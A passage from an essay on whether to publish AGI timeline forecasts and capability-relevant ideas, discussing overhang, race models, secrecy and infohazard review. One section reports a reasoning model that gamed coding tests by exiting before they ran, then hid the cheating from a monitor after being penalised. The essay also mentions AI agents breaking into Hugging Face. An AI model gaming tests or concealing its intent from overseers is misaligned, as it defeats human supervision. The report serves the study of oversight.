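Soares expects much of alignment to be slow because he thinks it needs new concepts. His example is general relativity, which required someone to go away and think for years. He also thinks that technical fields often build on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in them but not attached to them, finds better ones. Watching how existing systems behave is easier to divide among many people than developing new concepts. The usual reply is that far more talented people will work on alignment once a dangerous system exists. Soares accepts that this would supply many researcher-years, but he expects only a handful of calendar years to remain by then, because several groups will make the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and excited developers will persuade themselves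 that it is fine to continue.

One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineers often speed up enormously in wartime by working in parallel. Someone replied that engineers need to know what they are trying to build, and that nobody yet knows what aligning an AGI would involve, even in principle. The reply seems right about the theory Soares has in mind, but less so about testing and monitoring existing systems, which have become a large part of the field.

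Another commenter asked whether building AGI also needs slow, sequential work. If it does, a statement makes AGI arrive sooner only if it shortens that work. A benchmark result that helps a thousand engineers tune their models might then not speed up AGI at all, while naming the right architecture could save developers years of conceptual work that they couldn't have sped up any other way.

AI systems that do research may not remove this limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how fast technology would grow after AI automates research and development. If researchers can't divide the work freely, growth accelerates more slowly, and under a strict enough limit growth never explodes. The same limit would apply to a million AI alignment researchers, but it would also give them more time before capabilities outpaced their work.

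A reply to Soares gave a much lower estimate of the value of time. Its writer cared most about the period between people understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period is ten years, shortening it by a month loses between one part in 17,000 and one part in 8,000 of that value, at least 20 times less than the one in 370 above. On this view, the researcher could even do good by naming X, because people would understand the shape of AGI sooner and have more time to prepare, as long as AGI itself didn't move up by as much.

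### Using up the easy gains early

In 2023, Paul Christiano defended the publication of capability information by the evaluation group that later became METR. This is a narrower issue than whether to publish timelines. The information consisted of test tasks, scores, descriptions of what language-model agents do well and badly, and small improvements in the agents' design that are hard to separate from the results. These agents are language models with added software that lets them plan, use tools and carry out a task in many steps.

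He observed that companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in turning those models into agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, there would be a large overhang, meaning a stock of cheap improvements that somebody could later make very quickly. Work on agents now would use up some of these improvements, leaving fewer for developers who arrived later with more money. He guessed that bringing progress forward by one day now would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

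He also thought that time would be worth more later, because researchers could study failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and governments seemed to respond mainly to what AI could already do. For technical work, he guessed that a day with very powerful AI was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and often much more. For policy, he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

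If a day now is worth 1, his central guesses are that each day lost now returns half a day later and that a later day is worth 2. The net value is then −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. At the ends of his range, the net value is −1 + 0 × 2 = −1 with no return and −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8 with a return of 0.9. The table also includes two other values for a later day.

| Days returned later for each day lost now | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
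|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

AGI still arrives half a day sooner in his central case. The result is zero only because researchers lose a full day early on and gain half a day later, when they can do twice as much. The blogger's nine hours are already the amount by which AGI arrives sooner, so at a return of 0.5 they correspond to a lead of 18 hours today that shrinks to nine by the time of AGI.

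The return depends on which kind of progress somebody speeds up. Christiano pointed out that the return must average zero across all forms of progress, since advancing everything by a day brings AGI a day closer. He expected it to be above zero for neglected areas, because they can expand quickly later, and well below zero for computing hardware. At a return of −0.5, a day lost on hardware means losing two days' worth of time instead of none.

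Even so, by 2023 he believed that speeding up AI in general did more harm than good, because society had begun investing heavily in understanding the systems it had. He did think the world would have been safer if someone had built GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million on a huge number of worse computers, because further progress would then have been expensive and easier to regulate. He also tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he discouraged people from treating that as a reason to build them.

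### How well the return holds up

The 0.5 is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody has measured it. People have at least looked for precedents for a related idea, *hardware overhang*. If a government banned AI progress for five years while computers kept improving, developers might make a sudden leap when the ban ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar cases and answered "No." The discussion in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes land speed records as a partial exception, though the catching-up did not last, and mentions a somewhat similar case in the US navy between the world wars.

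The search doesn't refute Christiano, because these cases concern progress that stopped and restarted, while he was concerned with a field that investors had so far neglected. But he can't point to a well-known technology that lost half of an early gain. He acknowledged that others believed the opposite, that faster progress now creates momentum and speeds up later progress too. He thought both theory and the previous decade of AI favoured his view, but he didn't explain why. A commenter described one way momentum could work, saying that people who build agents today learn how to build them, so they would get more out of the next powerful model than people starting from nothing.

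Another commenter pointed out that if the next jump in capability is already dangerous enough to kill everyone, there will be no later period in which to get the half-day back. A day with powerful AI is also worth double only if people use it well, and Soares has questioned whether they would. He saw no workable plan for what to do on discovering that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and expected developers either to train their systems until the warning signs disappeared or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow right down.

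The calculation also changes with the date. Christiano compared 2023 with a future of more capable AI, and some of that AI now exists, so there is less reason in 2026 to count a later day as worth two present ones. Companies have also made agents one of their main products, and by his rule heavy investment reduces the return. If a later day is now worth 1.3 present ones and the return has fallen to 0.3, a day's acceleration gives −1 + 0.3 × 1.3 = −0.61. Both inputs are invented, but the true values have probably both fallen since 2023. Someone who helps developers improve language-model agents today should count most of the lost time as a net loss.

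The researcher's X could be different, because hardly anyone is investing in it. If developers would eventually find X anyway and then invest heavily in it, an early start might soften that later rush and recover much of the lost time. The case is stronger if X needs little computation, because with each year of waiting, there would be more computers on which someone could suddenly run it. But this assumes that somebody else would have found X before another approach led to AGI. If nobody would have, there would be no later rush to soften, and none of the lost time would be recovered.

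In his final overall comparison, Christiano made a "wild guess" that sharing capability information does 5 to 10 times more good than the acceleration does harm. The harm in that ratio can't be the zero from his central case, or the ratio would be meaningless. He was counting faster progress in machine learning generally, without relying on any special advantage of agents. He expected the information to teach outsiders, including policymakers, far more than people who already worked with the models every day. He also thought that the most eager developers were running short of computers and trained staff, so a little more excitement would not speed them up much.

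These are sensible reasons to think the ratio is above one, but they don't establish whether it is 2 or 20. They also apply to measurements of existing systems, so the range of 5 to 10 can't be applied to the researcher's account of an untried training method. Developers would learn something new from her description of X, and it would help a policymaker much less than a test result would.

### Whether agents turned out to be a safe design

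Christiano was calm about acceleration partly because he believed agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. When an agent solves a task in small steps written in ordinary language, people can check its work at many points. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with smaller models, which he thought were less likely to deceive the people training them. He wrote that agents might become as useful as people before any serious *reward hacking* occurred, in which a system earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't want.

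A commenter doubted that agents would stay like this. He expected developers to train them on long tasks in complicated environments and reward the outcome, which he considered one of the worst methods for safety. He also thought that AutoGPT, the most famous agent of the time, did not really work. Another reader answered with Voyager, in which a language model plays Minecraft fairly well by writing code. Voyager got worse when its makers removed parts of the software around the model. Christiano replied to the commenter that training on outcomes would make only a marginal difference to performance, and that models would keep reasoning in steps people could follow.

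The first part of his reply was wrong, at least for mathematics. DeepSeek's reasoning model made large gains there by being rewarded for its final answers, and nobody judged the steps in between. Christiano had distinguished this method from the one he considered safe, in which an overseer approves each action without waiting to see whether it works.

DeepSeek's model reasoned in words, but the first version mixed languages and was hard to read. When the team added a reward for sticking to one language, performance fell slightly, a small example of developers giving up some ability to keep a model readable.

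OpenAI researchers reported a more worrying case in March 2025. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. The model often wrote down what it was about to do, so a second model could catch much of the cheating by reading its reasoning. This supports Christiano's point that reasoning in words helps people supervise a system. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing such thoughts, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it, so this aid to supervision is fragile. This serious reward hacking appeared while agents still fell well short of a skilled person on long tasks.

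Methods like Sakana's, which store what a model learns in its weights, could make supervision even harder, because an overseer can read an agent's written notes but can't easily read weights.

So the safety bonus that Christiano gave to agents in 2023 should be much smaller for the agents that developers actually built. One participant in the discussion had anticipated this problem. He was less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents was harmless, but he still supported publishing evaluations because he accepted the separate argument that people need to understand what AI can do.

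### What rivals learn about each other

So far a statement has cost time. It could also make the remaining time more dangerous, by persuading competing developers to take fewer precautions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works; if it doesn't, there is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

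Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest level of safety at which the leader can stay ahead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

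The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that knows only its own strength takes big risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know their rivals' strength, even a strong leader takes risks if the rival is close behind. This makes full knowledge the worst condition in the first row, but not in the second.

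In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that includes luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where this e is the mathematical constant and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. Suppose two equally capable states start with full safety and one halves its safety. At *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%, which is hardly worth a 50% risk of disaster. At *m* = 6, it rises to 95%.

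In the main example, with high enmity, private knowledge was the most dangerous condition below a decisiveness of about 6, and public knowledge was above it. At low decisiveness, results depend heavily on luck, so a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, and publishing capabilities mainly reassures states that would otherwise fear they were behind. Even in a perfectly decisive race with the same enmity and range of capabilities, the 2013 formulas put the danger at about 49% under either condition, so public knowledge can be the most dangerous condition by only a small margin.

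Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it started a race in space. The two examples are not really independent, because they involve the same countries in the same month, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a Soviet missile. But the missile case is a warning about vague statements, because a boast that nobody could check made the United States hurry, and credible figures might have calmed it.

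In both models, "information" means knowledge of how capable each competitor is. Among public statements, a measurement that names the companies fits this best, since it shows who leads and by how much. A reader of Christiano's post worried that companies would compete for the top score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, whichever AI model achieved it. That would show the public what AI can do without revealing how close the rivals are to each other.

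Neither model includes an arrival time, and a forecast such as "even odds within ten years" doesn't reveal which company is ahead. A forecast could matter indirectly if it made governments think the race was more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that states which expect rapid progress also tend to believe that a small lead will settle the outcome, so they warn that unfounded hype could raise the danger. Their model doesn't show this, though, because it assumes that every state has the same correct belief about decisiveness.

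The models only partly fit the case of naming an architecture. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that AI teams know their resources but not which routes lead to AI, so they don't really know their own capability. A convincing argument for X would tell each team how well placed it was, which would move the race from the first column of the table towards the second and raise the risk. It would also change the teams' capabilities, which both models hold fixed. If the post helped laggards more than the leader, the gap would shrink, and a smaller gap is more dangerous when everyone can see it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, also suggests that closing the gap can be dangerous. When rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

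It is doubtful how much weight any of this deserves. In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. They note that leading AI companies were publishing their capabilities and still spending significantly on safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts.

Sharing technical ideas can sometimes prevent a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which promises in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The exchange works because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks its promise. But a researcher who publishes X gives it to every laboratory at once, gets no promise from any of them, and can't take it back.

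## Counting what silence and vagueness cost

If the researcher deletes her draft, she doesn't tell any laboratory about X, but she also doesn't tell the colleagues who might have used her reasoning or found a mistake in it. If she publishes her odds and only hints at the reason, her colleagues also have to decide what to do with a claim they can't check.

### What others can't do without the reasons

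In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's post, one commenter listed four harms of having little good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about how AGI will arrive, so they do less relevant work. They waste effort because each of them has to rework the same arguments and guess why others disagree. They find it harder to coordinate, and AI researchers outside the field take them less seriously.

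The commenter added that speaking is less dangerous when nobody has criticised an argument yet, because the argument is more likely to be wrong and so less likely to help a developer. This is also when the researcher has most to gain from criticism.

Other people's decisions also depend on when AGI arrives. In the discussion under Elmore's complaint about forecasts, tlevin gave several examples. A political campaigner needs to know whether the current US administration will make the main decisions, a student needs to know whether there is time for a doctorate, and a philanthropist needs to know whether to spend now. The value of current technical safety research depends on whether the most important systems will resemble today's, which is a question about architecture. If the researcher believes X will replace language models and says nothing, she leaves alignment researchers studying systems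 she expects to become obsolete.

Officials may need to know about architecture too. In a late 2021 written discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that people find better ways to control a technology once they know how it works. He said that international limits on computation had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning, when algorithms seemed to matter far more, and that knowing how uranium enrichment works had made it possible to design better arms control.

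Yudkowsky replied that specific knowledge about biological weapons had led to treaties that failed. Carl Shulman, another participant, said those treaties had no verification provisions because the great powers didn't care much about such weapons. The nuclear and chemical treaties did have such provisions, and they worked. If Shulman is right, details help governments that already want to control something. A government that relied on limiting computation would badly need to know if X required very little of it.

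Silence can also make a public debate one-sided. One participant in the 2019 discussion imagined Alice, who avoids talking about biological weapons because terrorists might take an interest. Someone else argues in a post that preparing for such weapons isn't worthwhile because they are too hard to use. Alice could refute the post by explaining how to use one, but she stays silent because the explanation would do more harm than the mistake.

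If people who expect AGI soon withhold their best reasons because they think those reasons are dangerous, the public will hear better arguments for long timelines than for short ones. Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for AGI coming soon convincing.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, argued in 2022 that such reticence had slowed the discussion of AGI among machine-learning researchers. Two comments lend this some support. A participant in the discussion under Elmore's post recalled that people outside MIRI's circle who wanted to hold a big event on AI safety were often discouraged. When someone else asked on Twitter whether people at OpenAI had really not widely discussed the risk of an AI catastrophe, given the company's origins, Michael Page answered that this was true, with some caveats.

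But reticence may not have been the main obstacle. A researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab replied to Bensinger that colleagues there treated any mention of AGI risk, even over lunch, as distracting, rude and a mark of low status. The researcher thought that most engineers take up an ethical problem when the people around them reward it, and that good arguments don't change much. Another reader thought AGI had become a disreputable subject because of the AI winters, periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

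These explanations are partly compatible with Bensinger's, because a taboo gives worried people a reason to keep quiet, and their silence leaves the taboo in place. But the explanations also suggest that an unknown blogger's post about timelines would have done little to change the field's habits.

### Secret reasons that bring in money

Taylor's main argument in 2019 was that many people benefit when others believe AGI is near. Companies attract investment, and organisations that say they are preparing for AGI attract donations and status. If such an organisation also keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it deserves the support.

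Taylor had heard people argue in conversations about AI risk that others will soon build AGI and won't make it safe, so we have to build it first and discuss strategy privately to keep others from getting the wrong ideas. She thought these claims rested mostly on frightening stories, with little evidence from history. They also justify giving the speaker more money and less scrutiny.

One critic thought Taylor was being unfair in calling this a scam if she only meant that honest people were unconsciously biased. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way.

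The critic also said that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards *long* timelines. In the critic's view, the optimism of business executives was irrelevant, because most of the people the critic knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because warning that a new technology brings great opportunities and great risks is a good advertisement for expert guidance.

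Someone else pointed out that most AI researchers in 2019 favoured long timelines and associated short ones with hype. They worried that the field would lose credibility and funding when the hype ended. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, and said people could analyse it along with the other pressures.

Incentives therefore push in both directions and are a poor guide to the date. One participant returned to the discussion six years later and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The people promoting AI in 2019 were right that it was underrated, whatever their motives. This is a reason not to dismiss a forecast because of the forecaster's incentives, but it does not weaken Taylor's objection to secrecy, which applies whether or not the forecast is correct.

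Taylor's critics answered that her position punishes people who really know something dangerous. If Alice is right that her reason for expecting AGI soon is hazardous, and she can't explain the hazard without giving the reason away, she must either reveal it or lose her reputation. One commenter thought this was a bad incentive in a field with so few researchers, and feared that the pressure to explain herself would also make Alice's research slower or worse.

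Taylor thought Alice could instead argue from historical cases or hypothetical situations. Or she could tell Carol, whom both she and the doubter trust, and Carol could tell the doubter how dangerous the information is. A critic wondered whether such arbiters exist, since people often trust someone like Carol because of private impressions that nobody else can check. Taylor replied that Carol needs the trust of only Alice and the doubter. This could work well between colleagues, but it would be much harder with a government or the public, because thousands of doubters would need to trust the same Carol.

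Giving only some of the reasons can also mislead people. One of Taylor's critics imagined having five reasons for keeping a discussion private, of which three are easy to state. Listeners who hear only those three may think they have heard the whole case. Similarly, if the researcher supports her even odds with public trends and leaves out X, a reader who finds the trends weak will think she is overconfident, and a reader who trusts her will think the trends are stronger than they are.

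Some vague statements confuse listeners without protecting a secret. When people say they have "short timelines", they may mean that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, or only that the chance is high enough to plan for, just as a 5% chance of having Lyme disease is worth acting on. Listeners can easily mistake the second meaning for the first, which a speaker can prevent by giving a probability.

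### What Ngo could test without the theory

In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky withheld a central reason for his view. He expected AI to become powerful suddenly, partly because humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees so quickly by evolutionary standards. He had an account of what made the difference, but he thought it would be a mistake to explain it directly. Ngo asked how they should proceed without it.

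Yudkowsky described the problem as a dilemma. If a theory about AGI capabilities is true, stating it does the world a disservice. If it is false, an argument based on it is unsound.

Yudkowsky tried to get around this by predicting how the details would change Ngo's mind. Some forecasters had estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing AGI with the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who learned anything specific about how the first AGI used computation would trust this comparison less. People who know how humans and computers use energy can see that the two amounts are almost unrelated, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

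Ngo said that details had moved him the other way. He had found the argument from human evolution fairly convincing, but after looking into it he concluded that the human leap was partly due to a sharp cultural change that would not happen when developers trained AI. Yudkowsky mentioned that AI has an advantage over brains because developers can run more of it. Ngo replied that it was hard at the time to improve a neural network by giving it more computation while it ran. Yudkowsky thought developers would probably invent better architectures for this before they reached AGI.

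OpenAI's o1 later did better when it had more time to think, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's point. But Ngo could assess that point only because Yudkowsky had stated it. Ngo couldn't tell whether the withheld account would also have survived his scrutiny.

Ngo therefore looked for experiments that didn't require the account. He suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 simple questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and said that for a fair comparison the people should read about 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing their own. He also doubted that the experiment would address the core of their disagreement, because he thought rearranging sentences about economics had very little to do with a talent for science.

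Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate an economics professor as an equal. Yudkowsky said a model could do this by repeating points it had read, without being able to do science. Ngo thought it would be very hard to verify that a point was new, and suspected that most professors had never made a new one. Well-reviewed scientific papers wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, because Yudkowsky had little faith in peer review. Ngo said this made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

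Yudkowsky's distrust of peer review would have caused that difficulty even if he had explained everything else, so withholding the account was only part of the problem. But because he withheld it, Ngo couldn't check whether it implied that these tasks were irrelevant to science. After this round, Soares, who was moderating, thought Ngo had learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's model, but Ngo wasn't sure he had learned much.

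The two still made some predictions that others can check. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct scientific papers, and he largely doubted that a GPT-5 with the same architecture and more training would either. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics with fairly shallow thinking, as it had played Go. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science. If one of Yudkowsky's predictions failed, readers would know that something in his model was wrong, but they would have trouble telling whether the error was in the part he had withheld.

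Ngo later asked whether Yudkowsky would publicly discuss the steps of thought needed to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky mentioned abandoning old generalisations, inventing new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask. He gave these steps because he hoped they were too general to help AI developers. Ngo said that going through them made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, but he couldn't tell how much of this came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic". The generality that may have made the answer safe also gave Ngo little to examine.

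### When people copy the number

People can repeat a number given without reasons more easily than they can examine it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen worried that stating probabilities contributes to information cascades, in which people adopt one another's conclusions and later listeners mistake the repeated conclusions for independent evidence.

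Suppose the researcher gives even odds within ten years, and nine colleagues who respect her adopt the same figure. A newcomer who asks all ten will think that ten experts reached it independently. If the researcher had published her reasons, the newcomer could see that all ten estimates depend on the same claim, and that one good objection to it would undermine them all.

Benson-Tilsen thought many people were deferring in this way and also picking up beliefs from other people's actions and moods. He suspected that this had made some of them too confident that AGI was near. Another forecaster believed that cascades had the opposite effect and were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were. As weak evidence, this forecaster cited a poll that asked people separately for their own view and for their view with everything taken into account. Either kind of error is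 easier to correct when people state what their estimates rest on.

Even a correct consensus can misdirect funding. Imagine ten funders who can each support three projects and who all give AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. If each chooses from the top of the same list, all their money will go to projects that help within ten years. A project that needs 30 years gets nothing, although every funder sees a 40% chance that AGI will take longer than ten. Benson-Tilsen added that people then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funding. Publishing reasons would not prevent this, because the mistake is in how the funders divide the work. Someone who announces a date should therefore mention the chance that it is wrong by decades.

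### What explicit talk has achieved

By 2022, open discussion had made AGI a much more respectable subject. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, pointed to surveys in which AI researchers considered AGI this century plausible, and to government reports that mentioned it without dismissing it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously. Someone trying to convince a sceptical official could now cite these public sources instead of relying on a secret.

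A commenter in the 2019 discussion cited a similar choice from about two decades earlier, over whether to publicise recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could repeatedly improve its own design. Publicity might have encouraged developers to build such systems sooner, but the commenter thought publishing had clearly been right. The benefit seems large, since much of the concern about AGI grew out of that idea, although nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not been publicised.

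It is harder to say how a date alone affects public opinion. West found that people who took short timelines seriously usually came to care about AI risk, but those people had also read the surrounding arguments. A survey experiment could separate the two influences by giving some respondents a forecast of AGI in three years and others an otherwise identical forecast of AGI in 30 years, then asking both groups how worried they are and which policies they support. Christiano's guess that sharing capability information does far more good than harm depends partly on short timelines making outsiders care more about AI risk.

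In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing AI progress on the grounds that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

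The US government was less receptive. Axios reported that within two days President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The essay probably made some difference, since Altman's pledge was a direct response to it. But before Amodei wrote it, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. So it is hard to tell how much the companies were reacting to his account of the speed of progress and how much to the summer's accidents. Amodei also runs one of the companies he wanted to slow down, so his success is weak evidence of what the researcher's blog post could achieve.

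### The case for talking less about timelines

Brundage thought further work on timelines had diminishing returns because earlier work had succeeded. Slightly better surveys and books were unlikely to persuade people who weren't persuaded by the existing ones.

He also doubted that better forecasts would help much with preparation. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were very confident that AI would get much better at language and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. This helped them prepare less than one might expect, because they still had to analyse the risks of each system, coordinate with other organisations and get the attention of people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Most of the measures he favoured, such as better risk assessment and serious regulation, made sense on any reasonable timeline.

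One commenter replied that very expensive projects are an exception. For a project that is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of AGI by then doubles the amount worth spending. If the median estimate for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to take effect loses more than half its importance. Brundage agreed that large investments in a favoured laboratory or in computation could depend more on timelines than his policy examples did, though he thought people might overrate timelines even there.

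His argument is mainly about the value of reducing uncertainty over the date, so it doesn't support keeping reasons secret. The researcher's draft could be useful to alignment researchers because they can learn about X from it, even if nobody changes their plans because of her odds.

Elmore thinks talk about timelines does harm. She has seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turns out to be worse. Some people who came to her for career advice assumed they couldn't do a PhD, as though they could do nothing useful before finishing it. She also thinks forecasts are a poor way to persuade the public or officials, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble about the date instead of facing the danger.

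Tlevin disagreed about the panic, at least in some cases. Someone who vaguely feels that AGI is inevitable may do nothing, and a specific forecast could make the problem seem more manageable. Another commenter agreed with Elmore that people talk about timelines far too much, but thought the difference between two, five and 20 years affects decisions. This seems about right. "Even odds within ten years" is enough for most people to plan with, and arguing about whether it should be eight or 12 adds little.

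Forecasters can also lose credibility when a predicted date passes and the event hasn't happened. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes people who had lived through warnings about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. They reacted to each new alarm with "Yep. This again." Someone who remembers a failed AI forecast may react the same way to a better one.

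The title of the scenario *AI 2027* could cause this problem. According to a footnote on its front page, its authors' median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in 2025 that he gave even odds by the end of 2028. They had chosen the title after a survey, and with hindsight Kokotajlo preferred the option without a year. Another participant in the same discussion said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. He therefore thought 2028 was a bad time to judge them, but people who remember only the title may do so anyway.

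A missed date should usually reduce trust in a forecaster by less than this. Suppose one person gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first gave that outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 90%. A listener who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by 1.8 to one, which is a modest change. A listener who heard only "AGI by 2028" from the first person will probably conclude that the forecast was simply wrong.

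Published reasons would also help people learn from the failure. If the first forecaster had assumed that computation would keep growing fourfold a year, readers in 2029 could check whether the growth had slowed. If the forecaster had relied on a secret design, readers couldn't tell whether the design had failed or nobody had tried it, and the forecaster could move the date back without explaining why.

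## Choosing how much to say, to whom, and who decides

Between the extremes of publishing the whole draft and deleting it, the researcher could give only part of her argument, show all of it to a few people, or wait. The table sets out five such options, and she can combine several of them.

| Option | What others gain | What still leaks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the odds and say how much depends on withheld reasons | A forecast they can discount | That she has a technical reason, and how strong she thinks it is | People repeat the number without the qualification |
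| Show the full draft to a few reviewers | Reviewers can find her mistakes and use her reasoning | X, to the reviewers and anyone they tell | The reviewers all think as she does, or a stranger mentions X |
| Delay publication | The same post, later | Nothing until then, unless someone talks | She keeps moving the date without a new reason |
| Publish a cryptographic hash of the draft | Nothing now, but proof later of what she wrote | That she has something to hide | She never reveals the text |
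| Pair the forecast with its risks | A reason for caution along with the date | Whatever the forecast itself reveals | Readers conclude that they must build AGI first |

### Saying how much is missing

In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's post, one participant suggested that a forecaster could publish a probability distribution and say what percentage of the reasoning behind it consists of technical views that will stay private. The forecaster could publish the rest of the reasoning, such as arguments from how often similar predictions have come true. The participant saw little downside in telling people which kinds of reasoning had persuaded the forecaster.

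A percentage of one's reasoning is hard to interpret, though, and two probabilities would be clearer. The researcher could write, "From public evidence alone, I would give AGI within ten years a 30% chance. For reasons I'm not publishing, I give it 50%." Her private reasons would then have multiplied the odds by about 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1. Readers can use the higher figure if they trust her judgement and the lower one if they don't. They can also see that the public trends aren't her whole case.

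This does tell people that she has a technical reason. If she is unknown, a developer learns almost nothing useful from it, because many people in AI claim to have an important secret. A famous scientist who has spent ten years on one approach would reveal much more with the same two sentences, since readers could easily guess the approach.

Some people are also worse off if they admit to withholding anything. A participant in the 2019 discussion gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and wants to hide an unpopular opinion. If she says "I'd rather not give my views on this" under her own name, she reveals that she has something to hide.

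### Asking a few people first

Someone with nearly the same problem as the researcher once asked LessWrong for advice. This person was writing a post about an architecture that might produce AGI within 3 to 5 years using existing technology, and wondered whether to discuss it only with people in AI safety. The replies disagreed sharply:

- One recommended starting with a small private discussion.
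- Another said that anyone who couldn't build the system themselves wasn't at the top of the field, so the design was probably wrong and they could safely publish it.
- A third commenter had specific ideas about what current AI lacked and kept them private. If the ideas were right, sharing them would speed up AGI, and if they were wrong, sharing them would do nothing, so the commenter saw only a downside. The commenter would reconsider if some piece of safety work came to depend on them.

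The second reply is right that an outsider's design is probably wrong, but its advice is poor because someone who is sure of that has no reason to publish the design, as another commenter pointed out. The third reply leaves out what the author could learn from critics and what colleagues could do with the ideas. A private review provides some of both benefits.

Another reply warned that advisers without full information will probably give the wrong advice, and that each adviser might do something the author doesn't like. The AI company Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) quantifies the second problem. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 21%. By the same arithmetic, it is 60% for ten reviewers and 86% for three. So the researcher should probably show the draft to two or three people, including someone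 likely to think X won't work. A reviewer employed by an AI developer might know the most about X, but would also be in the best position to use it.

### Waiting, or leaving proof

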